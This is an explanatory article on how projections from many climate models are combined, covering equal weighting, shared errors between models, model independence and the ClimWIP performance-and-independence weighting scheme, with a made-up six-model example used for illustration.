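# Combining climate models into one projection, and how the choice of models shapes the answer

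## Why there are many climate models and no known best one

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land change over time under given conditions, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Research institutes around the world maintain several dozen of these models. Given the same emissions, the temperatures they project for the end of this century differ by more than a degree, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth.

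Anyone who needs a figure for planning, such as an authority that builds flood defences, has to decide how to handle the differences between climate models' results. Some researchers average all the models equally. Others give more weight to models that reproduce the past climate well and are least similar to the others, or leave some models out. Still others report a range instead of merging the results. The choice affects how much warming people expect, so it matters why the models differ and why no one has been able to identify the best one.

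### What a climate model computes

The most complete climate models are Earth system models. They have separate components for the atmosphere, the ocean, ice, land and, increasingly, the carbon cycle (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026, *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*). The model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid of boxes and stores numbers for each box, such as temperature, pressure, wind and moisture. It uses known equations of physics to calculate their values a short time later, typically some minutes, and then repeats the calculation from the new values. A run to 2100 takes more than a million such steps.

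The boxes are commonly around 100 kilometres wide, while a single cloud may be one kilometre wide, so the equations cannot represent it directly. A finer grid helps, but halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times as much computing, because it quadruples the number of columns of air and requires a time step half as long. Modellers therefore use a formula, called a parameterization, to estimate the combined effect of small-scale processes in a box from the box's average conditions. A simple cloud formula might start to fill a box with cloud once the box's average humidity passes a certain threshold. That threshold is part of the formula and not a property of real clouds, so it cannot be measured, and the modelling team has to choose a value that gives a realistic climate.

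Some parameterizations rest on well-established theory, but Katzenberger and colleagues say those for clouds and turbulence are still very uncertain. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values in the formulas. Structural uncertainty is the deeper problem that no values would make a model match the observations perfectly, because the model lacks some processes and only approximates others.

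Clouds are one reason competent teams can build models that project different amounts of warming. Low clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If warming reduces them, the surface absorbs more sunlight and warms further, which climate scientists call a feedback. Two cloud formulas can both reproduce today's climate reasonably well but give different results for a world three degrees warmer, where there are no observations to check them against. *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project (CFMIP) contribution to CMIP7* (Ceppi, Bodas-Salcedo, Zelinka and colleagues, 2026) describes a project dedicated to this problem within CMIP7, the current round of international model comparisons.

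Two standard numbers summarise how strongly a model responds to carbon dioxide:

- **Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS)** is the long-run warming after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles.
- **Transient climate response (TCR)** is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year. That takes about 70 years, since 1.01 to the power of 70 is almost exactly 2.

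TCR is smaller than ECS because the ocean is still taking up heat when carbon dioxide reaches double its starting level. Both values emerge from a model's formulas instead of being entered directly by the modellers. The real planet also has an ECS. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

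### Projections and their three sources of uncertainty

To estimate the climate of 2100, a modeller also needs an assumption about what people will emit until then. An emissions scenario provides one by describing how emissions could develop as energy systems and land use change. Running a model under a scenario produces a projection, which gives the warming that would follow if emissions took that course, whereas a forecast states what will happen. *Framing, Context and Methods* (Chen, Rojas and colleagues, 2021), the opening chapter of the IPCC's report on the physical science, therefore leaves the likelihood of individual scenarios outside the assessment.

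Emissions are one source of uncertainty about future warming. The new scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (van Vuuren and colleagues, 2026) range from strict climate policy to a rollback of existing policy. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) puts warming in 2100 at 1.6°C to 3.3°C above pre-industrial levels, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set. The high end is lower because a century dominated by coal no longer looks plausible. These are central estimates, however, and CMIP notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, given the uncertainty about the climate system.

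Another source of uncertainty is internal variability, the natural fluctuation of the climate without any outside cause. El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, is the best-known example. Such fluctuations can mask or strengthen the effect of human emissions for a decade or more, especially within a single region. Modellers measure internal variability by running one model many times under one scenario, changing only the starting conditions slightly, so that any differences between the runs are due to it. NCAR's *Chapter 7*, a training text on uncertainty from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, gives an example for northern South America in which two such runs differ by 1°C in average temperature for 2081–2100. The effect on the global average is much smaller because warm and cool regions partly cancel out.

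The rest of the spread comes from differences between the models. IPCC's *Box 4.1 Figure 1* compares these differences with the effect of chance. It plots 39 models under a single middle-of-the-road scenario, together with 50 runs of one Canadian model that show how much of the spread chance alone could produce. Knutti and colleagues regard the imperfection of the models as by far the largest contribution to the uncertainty once the scenario is fixed. How much each source matters depends on the quantity being projected. For regional rainfall, the choice of scenario often matters little compared with the choice of model.

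These sources of uncertainty have to be handled differently. A planner can look at several scenarios separately, and a modeller can average out internal variability with more runs. But more runs of the same model don't change its cloud formulas, so models will still differ, and the planner has to decide how to combine their results.

### CMIP and the ensemble of opportunity

Comparing models is only useful if they have all run the same experiments. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an international activity within the World Climate Research Programme, designs these common experiments and helps to distribute the results (Dunne et al., 2025, *An evolving CMIP7 and Fast Track in support of future climate assessment*). The institutes that build the models, known as modelling centres, run the experiments on their own computers and publish the output in a standard format.

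To take part, a centre has to complete a set of entry experiments that CMIP lists on its website. They include a control run with pre-industrial conditions and a simulation of the historical period. In a third experiment, carbon dioxide rises 1% a year, which yields the TCR. In a fourth, it quadruples at once, and modellers estimate the ECS from how the temperature then changes. There are also simulations of future scenarios and experiments from 42 community projects on particular questions.

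A multi-model ensemble is a set of projections from different models under the same conditions. These ensembles have grown much larger. Knutti and colleagues studied one from CMIP's third phase, with 23 models from 16 institutions in 11 countries. Katzenberger and colleagues count over 84 models from at least 43 institutes available through CMIP by April 2026.

Climate scientists call CMIP an ensemble of opportunity because it consists of whatever models the centres chose to submit. Knutti and colleagues point out that the models are neither a random nor a systematic sample, so their average and spread can't be treated like an opinion poll's best guess and margin of error. They also note that most centres submit only the version they consider best, which means the ensemble may well be narrower than the full range of models compatible with the evidence. It can also contain near-duplicates,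 since some newer groups run adapted versions of models that others built.

Practical circumstances also affect how many models there are. The team behind the German model ICON-XPP decided to use two variants of it for CMIP7 after a new land-surface component was not ready in time for the compressed schedule, according to a report from DKRZ, Germany's climate computing centre. The decision was a sensible response to a deadline, but it was unrelated to how likely either variant is to be right.

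Knutti and colleagues show how such accidents can mislead. In the third phase of CMIP, the two lower-emission scenarios appeared to have a wider range of warming in 2100 than the high one, although the spread between models should grow roughly in proportion to the warming. This happened because fewer models had run the high scenario. When the researchers kept only the models that had run all the scenarios, the ranges for the lower ones shrank considerably. They warn that projections may also shift from one phase of CMIP to the next because different models take part, even if scientific understanding has not changed.

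### Where CMIP7 stands

That warning is timely because CMIP is moving from its sixth phase to its seventh. CMIP6 supplied most of the model results for the IPCC's 2021 report, which combined them with observational evidence instead of relying on equal weight for every model (*Chapter 4*, 2021). In May 2026, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, scientists and staff who help to run CMIP, wrote in *Guest post* (2026) that they expected more than 30 centres to contribute to the seventh phase, with the first data by the summer and wider publication by the end of the year. Centres are to run the highest- and lowest-warming pathways first, because researchers on regional climate, ice sheets and climate impacts need those results to start their own work.

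Preparations have run late. In a November 2025 survey, around 14 centres said they intended to deliver their first runs by 1 July 2026, according to input4MIPs' *2026-02-12 update* (2026), a bulletin on the models' input data. In February, CMIP's leaders advised centres to repeat their historical simulations if possible, because of an error in the ozone data. The inputs for the first two scenarios were not complete until April, and the data portal, due to open on 11 May, was ready on 4 June. These dates come from CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), the project office's messages to the centres.

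At the start of September, Hausfather wrote that modelling groups were just getting started on the full simulations. Some results existed by mid-November, when EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), an online seminar of a European modelling project, covered data that centres had submitted to the portal or were about to submit. CLIVAR, an international research programme on climate variability, plans a workshop in January 2027 to analyse the runs available by then, ahead of an IPCC deadline that it gives as 15 March. As of December 2026, the CMIP7 archive is therefore incomplete, and CMIP6 is still the latest complete generation for testing methods of combining models.

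### Why nobody can score a projection to 2100

Weather forecasters also have competing models, but they can compare them easily because they can check each forecast against the actual weather within days. After a year, each model has a record of hundreds of errors, which forecasters can use to rank the models, correct the recurring errors or decide how much to trust each model.

Researchers cannot check a projection for 2100 until that year, when the model behind it will be long out of use. Waiting even a few decades for results would take too long, because by then the centres will have replaced their models several times. Chen and colleagues judge that past projections of global temperature are broadly consistent with what happened afterwards, especially after allowing for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. This supports climate modelling as a whole, but it is much less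 help in choosing between two current models, neither of which existed when those projections were made.

Researchers test models against the past and present climate, but this does not produce a clear winner. Knutti and colleagues found that models that do well on one quantity tend to do well on others, but that the best model for temperature is not necessarily the best for anything else. A ranking therefore depends on which quantities the researcher chooses, and using it to judge projections assumes that a model with large errors in the past will also have large errors in the future.

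Machine learning has not solved this problem. Gavin (2026) reports in *AI and climate modeling update*, on the blog RealClimate, that weather models trained on past data now match and sometimes beat physics-based ones on some short-term measures. But when researchers tested emulators of the atmosphere by raising the ocean temperature uniformly, the responses were very diverse and mostly unreliable. The emulators had learned correlations that hold in the present climate, such as tomorrow's weather being much like today's. They have no sensitivity to carbon dioxide, so they are an extreme case of models that do very well on the data they can be scored on but poorly on what matters for 2100. Gavin therefore concludes that physics-based models are still necessary.

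### An invented ensemble of six models

A made-up example illustrates what the different methods do. Suppose there are only six climate models, A to F, and all have run the same emissions scenario. Models E and F share most of their code. The table shows the warming each model projects by 2100 and the warming trend it simulates for a past period. The observed trend over that period, also invented, is 0.19°C per decade.

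| Model | Warming by 2100 (°C) | Simulated past trend (°C per decade) | Difference from observed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| C | 2.7 | 0.20 | +0.01 |
| D | 2.9 | 0.21 | +0.02 |
| E | 3.9 | 0.27 | +0.08 |
| F | 4.4 | 0.30 | +0.11 |

The trend in this example is invented. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts actual human-induced warming at 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025. The example is also simpler than a real ensemble, because ranking its models by past trend gives exactly the same order as ranking them by future warming.

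Three simple rules give three different answers:

- **Count every model equally.** The six projections add up to 18.6, and dividing by six gives a multi-model mean of 3.1°C.
- **Give each code family one vote.** E and F now count as a single model with their average of 4.15°C. The five votes add up to 14.45, which gives 2.9°C.
- **Drop E and F.** The remaining four projections add up to 10.3, which gives 2.6°C.

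These calculations differ only in the combined share of E and F, which goes from a third to a fifth to zero. Each rule has some justification. E and F may be two separate pieces of evidence, or more like one piece counted twice. Their past trends are well above the observed one, which could mean that they respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. But internal variability may have reduced the observed warming over that period, in which case the mismatch would overstate their error.

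The highest and lowest answers differ by about half a degree. Hausfather gives 2.9°C in 2100 for the new scenario that continues current policies and 3.3°C for the one in which governments roll them back, a difference of 0.4°C. In this example, the choice of averaging rule changes the result slightly more than that change in policy would.

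## One model, one vote

The simplest way to combine climate models is to count each one equally, a rule climate scientists call "one model, one vote". For the invented ensemble, this gives a multi-model mean of 3.1°C. Katzenberger and colleagues report that most studies of future climate impacts still use the rule, although critics object that it ignores differences in quality between models.

### Reasons to count every model equally

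Giving one model more weight than another requires a measure of quality, and climate scientists haven't agreed on one. Knutti and colleagues point out that the number of possible measures is practically infinite and that many are defensible. The IPCC's 2007 report assessed the models as a group, without ranking them, and showed either their equal-weighted average or the individual results.

Poorly chosen weights can also make a projection worse. Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* (2011) argues that this risk outweighs the likely benefit unless what scientists can observe is clearly related to what they want to predict. It concludes that equal weights may well be "the safer and more transparent way to go" for many purposes. Knutti and colleagues likewise warn that false confidence from bad weights may do more damage than the information lost by treating all models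 alike.

Equal weighting also has practical advantages. The models come from institutes in many countries, and giving each the same weight avoids arguments about whose model deserves more influence. It prevents analysts from adjusting the weights after seeing the result.

Under this rule, somebody still has to decide which models belong in the average. Katzenberger and colleagues note that the IPCC's 2007 report included projections only from models with a predecessor in an earlier generation. Centres also retire old models, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. A centre that submits two versions of its model gets two votes.

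### What averaging guarantees

The main mathematical argument for the average is that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A short derivation, which Weigel also gives, shows how much they cancel.

Let *m* be the projection of one model, *M* the mean of all the projections and *x* the true value. The model's error can be split into two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's own error:

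*m* − *x* = (*m* − *M*) + (*M* − *x*)

Squaring both sides gives the square of each part, plus twice their product. Now take the average over all models. The product term disappears, because the distances from the mean are positive for some models and negative for others and always add up to zero. What remains is:

average of (*m* − *x*)² = average of (*m* − *M*)² + (*M* − *x*)²

The first term on the right is the spread of the ensemble, known in statistics as the variance. Moving it to the other side gives the result:

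**squared error of the mean = average squared error of the models − spread**

The spread is never negative, so the mean's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of the models. To check this on the invented ensemble, suppose the true warming is 2.8°C.

| Model | Projection (°C) | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
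| C | 2.7 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| D | 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 3.9 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| F | 4.4 | 2.56 | 1.69 |
| **Average** | **3.1** | **0.707** | **0.617** |

The two averages differ by 0.09, which is the square of 0.3, and the mean is 0.3°C too high. A model picked at random would do much worse, with an expected squared error of 0.707, which corresponds to an error of about 0.84°C.

But C and D each miss the true value by only 0.1°C, so both beat the mean, and B does as well as the mean. Anyone who knew this beforehand would use C or D, but nobody can know it until 2100. The mean can also beat every model, although Weigel writes that at least one model always equals or beats it. If two models project 2°C and 4°C and the truth is 3°C, the mean is exactly right and both models are wrong.

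The guarantee is also limited, because it compares the mean only with the models that went into it. If the true warming were 4.4°C, the equation would still hold, but the mean would be 1.3°C too low. A wider spread also doesn't necessarily make the mean more accurate. Adding a seventh model that projects 7.3°C would widen the spread but move the mean from 3.1°C to 3.7°C, further from the assumed truth of 2.8°C.

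Averaging looks better when the comparison covers many places and quantities, because few models are good at everything. Suppose model C is off by 0.1°C in one region and by 0.9°C in another, while the mean is off by 0.3°C in both. C is more accurate in the first region, but its squared errors add up to 0.82, against 0.18 for the mean. Weigel describes the same pattern in weather and seasonal forecasting, where a combination usually beats any single model in the long run because the strengths of individual models vary so much with the situation.

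### How the mean compares with observations

Real ensembles behave much the same way. Knutti and colleagues report that, over several generations of models, the multi-model mean mostly agreed better with the observed present-day climate than any single model did. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, say, slightly more cautiously, that the mean generally outperforms most if not all of the models.

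Katzenberger and colleagues give an example from CMIP6 involving the Western Pacific pattern, a recurring winter arrangement of air pressure over the North Pacific. Researchers compared 56 models with observations and found that the models' mean reproduced the pattern better than most, but not all, of the individual models.

This is good evidence that the mean describes today's climate well, but it does not show that the mean will be right about the future. Part of the success is arithmetic, since the mean has to do at least as well as the models do on average. Another part may come from tuning, in which modellers choose the uncertain values in their formulas so that the simulated climate looks realistic. Tuning pulls the models towards the observations from both sides, so their average ends up close. Modellers cannot tune to observations from 2100, so errors in projected warming may all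 lie on the same side.

In the invented ensemble, the six simulated past trends average 0.21°C per decade, close to the observed 0.19°C. But this match would be the same whether the true warming by 2100 turned out to be 2.2°C or 4.4°C.

Averaging also removes important information about some quantities, most clearly rainfall. If one model projects severe drying in one region and another model projects it a few hundred kilometres away, their average shows only moderate drying in both places. Knutti and colleagues found that nearly every CMIP3 model had some land areas where annual rainfall fell by more than 15% per degree of global warming, but the multi-model mean had none. They calculated that, if any one of the models might be right, the expected change in rainfall was about 50% larger than the mean suggested. A farmer who relied on the averaged map could therefore underestimate the risk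 of a drought severe enough to kill crops.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The most important objection to equal weighting is that climate models share errors. If every model lacks the same process, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't cancel the error.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let σ (sigma) be the typical size of a single model's error, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of two models, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Assume that these values are the same for all models and pairs. Each model's squared error, σ², then has a shared part, ρσ², and an individual part, (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging *N* models divides the individual part by *N* but leaves the shared part as it was:

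squared error of the mean = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

As *N* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the typical error approaches σ√ρ, so adding more models cannot reduce the error below that value. The table shows the typical error of the mean as a fraction of a single model's error, first for unrelated errors and then for a correlation of 0.25.

| Number of models | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
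|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of only 0.25, averaging five models gives most of the possible improvement, and half the error remains however many models the average includes.

Knutti and colleagues compared the surface temperatures of each CMIP3 model for 1980–1999 with a reference dataset based on observations. They then averaged many random subsets of the models and measured how the error changed as the subsets grew. The error fell considerably only up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. With 22 models, it was two to three times as large as it would have been if the models' errors had been unrelated. By extrapolation, about half the typical error would remain even with an infinite number of models of the same quality.

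In maps of the errors, any two models tended to have similar patterns, with correlations of up to 0.9 for models from the same institution. Large errors also shrank less than small ones when the researchers averaged the models. Many of the large errors had known causes that affect most models, such as mountains and coastal ocean currents too small for the models' grids to represent.

Knutti and colleagues also found that the average of a few of the best models matched observed temperatures better than the average of all of them. This is weak evidence against equal weights, because they picked the best models using the same temperatures on which they then scored them. Such a selection is bound to do well on that test, and it may do no better than the full set on another quantity or in another century.

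The calculation above also supports equal weights. If the models have unequal weights that add up to 1, the individual part of the error is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights instead of by 1/*N*. That sum is smallest when all the weights are equal, and the shared part of the error is the same whatever the weights are. So equal weights are the best choice if a researcher has no reason to think that some models have larger errors than others, or that some pairs are more alike than others.

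In practice, however, some pairs clearly are more alike than others.

### Families of models

Modelling centres often borrow from each other. For example, Katzenberger and colleagues note that American, Canadian, British and Norwegian models all use the same scheme for calculating how radiation passes through clouds. Many centres also use the same ocean model, NEMO. Some centres submit several versions of one model that differ only in how fine the grid is or whether the vegetation can change.

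Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) traced these relationships in a family tree of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP, according to the science magazine Eos. They focused on the atmospheric code because cloud processes probably contribute most to uncertainty about climate sensitivity. A summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a climate service at the University of Victoria in Canada, lists 14 families. The three largest account for about 70% of the models in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5, so one model, one vote gives them about the same share of the weight in the CMIP6 average.

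The researchers then recalculated the averages with related models sharing a vote. This lowered the average climate sensitivity of CMIP6 by about 0.25°C but barely changed that of CMIP5, which brought the two generations closer together. Part of the apparent rise in climate sensitivity from CMIP5 to CMIP6 therefore came from a change in the mix of model families rather than from new knowledge about the climate.

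Models with a common origin can still produce different results. The six CMIP6 models descended from the atmosphere model of Britain's Hadley Centre responded similarly and had above-average sensitivities, but the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, each covered a wide range around the overall average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium explains that centres tune shared components separately, which can change a model's behaviour substantially. Counting the six Hadley models separately probably exaggerates how much evidence they provide, but treating each of the two largest families as a single model would discard real differences.

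### What it means for models to be independent

The family tree is one of several ways to decide whether models are independent, and these sometimes give different answers. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) review the main ones in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. They begin by pointing out that models should be alike in some respects, because all of them are supposed to resemble the real climate. It isn't a problem if two models use the same well-established equations for the motion of air. Independence matters where the evidence leaves room for different approaches, as it does with clouds.

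An advantage of defining independence by ancestry is that researchers can assess it before seeing any results. One study in the review found that sharing even a single component, such as the ocean or sea-ice model, made two models' results measurably more similar. But centres do not always publish their code, and version numbers do not reliably indicate how much a model has changed.

Other researchers compare the models' output and treat models with similar results as dependent. This requires no knowledge of the code, and it usually groups models from the same institution together. However, two models may give similar results because both are right, and reducing their influence would then penalise accuracy. Annan and Hargreaves found that a French and an American model had unusually similar temperature maps but no obvious connection. They argue that such a coincidence may reveal something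 about the real climate and should not reduce either model's weight.

Researchers can also compare the models' errors, meaning their differences from observations. Two accurate models on opposite sides of the observed value then count as independent, even if their results are close. But different sets of observations can disagree, so the answer may depend on which one the researcher uses.

Annan and Hargreaves propose a definition from probability theory. Two models are independent if learning the results of one would not help a researcher predict the results of the other, given what the researcher already knows about the whole ensemble. They tested the idea on 25 CMIP3 simulations, which included nine pairs from the same institutes. For a model in one of these pairs, the task was to pick out the other model from the same institute among the remaining 24, using climate maps alone. A blind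 guess would give the right model a probability of about 0.04. Giving higher probabilities to the most similar maps raised this to about 0.09, so models from the same institute are clearly related but far from identical.

Annan and Hargreaves accept that, under this definition, whether two models are independent depends on what the researcher knows. Oddly, someone who doesn't know that two institutes share code may therefore reasonably regard their models as independent.

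The choice of definition matters because people often take agreement between models as a sign that a result is reliable. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) object that agreement does not confirm anything unless the models are independent.

### How many models are there really?

Some researchers have tried to measure the overlap between models by estimating how many independent models the actual ensemble is equivalent to. One way to do this uses the formula for shared errors. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.25, the average of 22 models is only as accurate as the average of 3.5 models with unrelated errors. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the figure above 4, which is 1 divided by the correlation.

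Another estimate puts the effective number for CMIP3 at eight. Annan and Hargreaves think even this low number leads to absurd conclusions. If there were eight independent models, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight would err in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. It would then be more than 99% certain that the true value of climate sensitivity, or of anything else the models calculate, lies between the lowest and highest model results. Annan and Hargreaves consider such certainty unrealistic because all climate models share limitations.

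They also show that a few near-duplicates do little harm to the accuracy of an average. In their example, an ensemble of 15 independent models gains close copies of eight of them. With all the models still counted equally, the effective number falls only from 15 to 14.6. They add that duplicates would matter more if a few groups of near-identical models came to dominate a future ensemble. The large families in CMIP6 bring it closer to that situation, although many of their members differ too much to count as copies.

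These calculations describe how accurate an average typically is, but a particular result can still change noticeably. In the invented ensemble, giving E and F one shared vote lowers the projection from 3.1°C to 2.9°C. Because the relationship between two models doesn't show whether they are wrong, this change can make the projection better or worse. It is an improvement if the true value is 2.8°C, but not if it is 3.5°C.

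### Is the truth at the centre or just another draw?

The disagreement about effective numbers stems from a more basic question about how the models relate to the real climate. Researchers have answered that question in two ways.

In the first, known as "truth plus error", each model is like a measurement of the real climate with some random error, so the models scatter around the truth. This seems natural, since every centre is trying to simulate the same planet. It also suits questions that should have a single correct answer. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that a perfect model ought to match the observed long-term average climate, so any difference from it is an error, and the errors of independent models should cancel. On this view, each additional model makes the average more accurate, just as repeated measurements of a table give a more precise length.

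The second view treats the real climate as one more draw from the same distribution as the models. Modellers make many decisions about how to represent the climate, based on honest but uncertain beliefs. If their uncertainty is about as large as their errors, the real climate will look like a typical member of the ensemble. It may be near the centre or towards the edge, and beyond a certain point, adding more models won't bring the average any closer to it.

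The choice strongly affects how certain a projection seems. The invented ensemble has a sample standard deviation of 0.86°C. The next table shows what the typical error of the mean would be if adding more models left that spread unchanged.

| Number of models | Truth plus error (°C) | Truth as another draw (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 24 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 96 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The two assumptions also give different chances that the truth lies between the lowest and highest projections, 2.2°C and 4.4°C. If each of the six models is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the chance is 97%. If the truth is another draw from the same distribution as the models, it is equally likely to fall in any of the seven intervals that the six projections create. Five of these intervals lie inside the range, so the chance is 71%.

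In *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, a blog post about a paper written with Hargreaves, Annan (2010) argues against truth plus error. Nobody knows the truth, so there is no way to build models that scatter evenly around it. If there were, scientists could get nearly perfect predictions by building more models, without learning anything new about the climate. The assumption also gives implausibly precise results, such as a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 2.7°C to 3.4°C from the CMIP3 models. The IPCC's likely range from 2021 is wider, at 2.5°C to 4°C, even though it has a lower confidence level and rests on much more evidence. Treating the truth as another draw from the same distribution as the models gives 2.1°C to 4.4°C, which Annan considers reasonable, though with so few models the ends of the range depend on the outliers.

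Annan and Hargreaves also tested the second view with a rank histogram, a standard tool in weather forecasting. At each place on the map, they noted where the observed value ranked among the models' values. If the observations are like another draw, every rank should occur about equally often. If the models' range is too narrow, the observations will too often fall below or above all the models' values. For temperature, rainfall and air pressure, the ranks were fairly close to even. The middle ranks were somewhat too common, so the spread of the models was, if anything, too wide.

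A reader of the post objected that observations contain natural fluctuations, so they would differ from the models' average even if the models were scattered around the truth. Annan replied that the test used long-term averages, in which such fluctuations are very small compared with the models' errors.

Under the second view, the models' errors should also be correlated, because each error is the difference between a model and the same real climate. If the real climate varies as much as the models do, the correlation should be 0.5, compared with 0 under truth plus error. The errors that Knutti and colleagues measured in CMIP3 temperatures correspond to a value between about 0.25 and 0.4, so neither view fits exactly. The real climate was closer to the centre of the models than a typical model was, but not close enough for the errors to cancel.

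Later work supports this intermediate picture. In *Understanding the Distribution of Multimodel Ensembles*, Christiansen (2020) analysed CMIP5 with a statistical model that includes both views as extreme cases, and this model described the ensemble remarkably well. Treating the truth as another draw was the better assumption, except for averages over large areas. Christiansen suggests in a conference abstract that this exception could arise because centres may tune their models to large-scale features, such as the global average temperature. Tuning would pull the models towards the observed values of those features but not of finer details.

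If that explanation is right, truth plus error fits the present climate best for the global average only because modellers had observations to aim at. They have none for 2100, so a good fit today is a poor reason to expect the models to scatter evenly around the true warming. It is safer to assume that the real warming could lie anywhere within their range, and possibly outside it. Annan considers one model, one vote a reasonable starting point on this view, while acknowledging that the tests do not show that the models predict the future well.

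## Weighting models by performance and independence

Equal weights are the best choice for a researcher who has no reason to prefer one climate model to another. Many climate scientists think they have reasons, because some models reproduce the observed climate much better than others and some are closely related. When they average the models, they therefore use a performance weight, which is larger for models that reproduce observations better, and an independence weight, which is smaller for models that resemble others in the ensemble.

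### Why some scientists reject equal votes

Reto Knutti, who led the 2009 study of shared errors, later became a prominent advocate of weights. In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) list four assumptions behind giving every model equal weight. The models have to be reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around the real climate, and the range of their projections has to match scientists' actual uncertainty. They argue that, strictly speaking, none of the four is true. The range can even be too wide. For example, adding a model of Venus to an ensemble would increase the spread without adding any information about the Earth.

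Knutti and colleagues' main example is Arctic sea ice. Some models have almost no ice left in September today, while others have more ice in 2100 than the Arctic has now. Neither can show when the ice will disappear. Researchers can't fix this by subtracting a model's present error, because ice that has already melted in the model cannot melt again. Knutti and colleagues instead weighted the models by how well they matched four observed features of Arctic ice and temperature. The weighted average showed a faster decline than the unweighted one, with Septembers close to ice-free by 2100 under a medium-emissions scenario. They conclude that weighting all models equally makes no sense for at least some questions.

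Badly chosen weights can make a projection worse, which is the usual objection to weighting. Knutti and colleagues accept that equal weights may be safest where nobody knows which observations matter, but they think this danger is often overstated. If a measure of performance is unrelated to the projection, its weights are effectively random, and random weights hardly change the average of a large ensemble. They add that scientists should be "just as concerned about not weighting" when they know poor models or copies are distorting the result.

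Another objection to weighting is that researchers disagree about what makes a model good. One answer is to judge which models are adequate for a particular purpose, rather than look for the best model overall. The same model could then have a large weight in projections of Arctic ice and a small one in projections of rainfall in India.

Sea ice is an unusually clear case, because a model without ice can't project its loss. Global warming is harder, because a model that is a degree too cold today may still warm by the right amount. Researchers therefore need to find other features of the present climate that help predict future warming.

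### From rewarding agreement to discounting it

*Calculation of average, uncertainty range, and reliability of regional climate changes* (Giorgi and Mearns, 2002) introduced reliability ensemble averaging. This method gave a model more weight if it reproduced the present climate well and if its projected change was close to those of the other models.

That second criterion treats agreement as a sign of reliability, which is nearly the opposite of an independence weight. A model that projects an unusual change loses influence even if it is the only one to include an important feedback. Near-copies of a model pull the average towards themselves, so they all appear reliable. In *Upgrades to the reliability ensemble averaging method for producing probabilistic climate-change projections*, Xu, Gao and Giorgi (2010) dropped the agreement criterion and weighted models by performance alone. They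 found that models differed so much in how well they simulated rainfall that weighting was a useful way to account for the differences.

If models are weighted by performance alone, a duplicated model still counts twice. In *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017) set two requirements for the weights they prepared for the Fourth National Climate Assessment, a US government report. Adding a copy of a model already in the ensemble should change the result as little as possible, and so should adding a poor model.

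Their formula is essentially the same as the one in Knutti's paper and is now best known as ClimWIP, short for "climate model weighting by independence and performance". Its main application to global warming is *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020).

### How ClimWIP calculates the weights

Researchers first choose the diagnostics, which are the features of the climate on which they will compare the models with observations. Brunner and colleagues chose five for performance, all from 1980 to 2014 and all as maps of the whole globe:

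- the pattern of temperature, after subtracting the global average
- the variability of temperature from year to year
- the pattern of air pressure at sea level, again without the global average
- the variability of that pressure
- the temperature trend

They subtracted the global averages because a model's error in today's global temperature is unrelated to how much warming it projects. Of the diagnostics, the trend is the most closely related to future warming, but internal variability also affects it the most. Two runs of the same model can have trends about as different as those of two separate models, so a model could match the observed trend by luck. Using several diagnostics reduces the effect of a lucky match on any one. In the final version, the trend makes up half of the score and the other four diagnostics share the rest.

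For each diagnostic, the researchers next calculate the typical difference between a model's map and the observed one across all grid points. They divide this by the median for all models, to make temperature and pressure differences comparable, and combine the results into a single distance *D* for each model. They also calculate a distance *S* between every pair of models, using only the maps of average temperature and average pressure, which earlier work had found to be good at identifying related models.

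The formula then turns the distances into weights. For model *i*, it is:

weight = exp(−(*D*ᵢ/σD)²) / (1 + sum of exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/σS)²) over all other models *j*)

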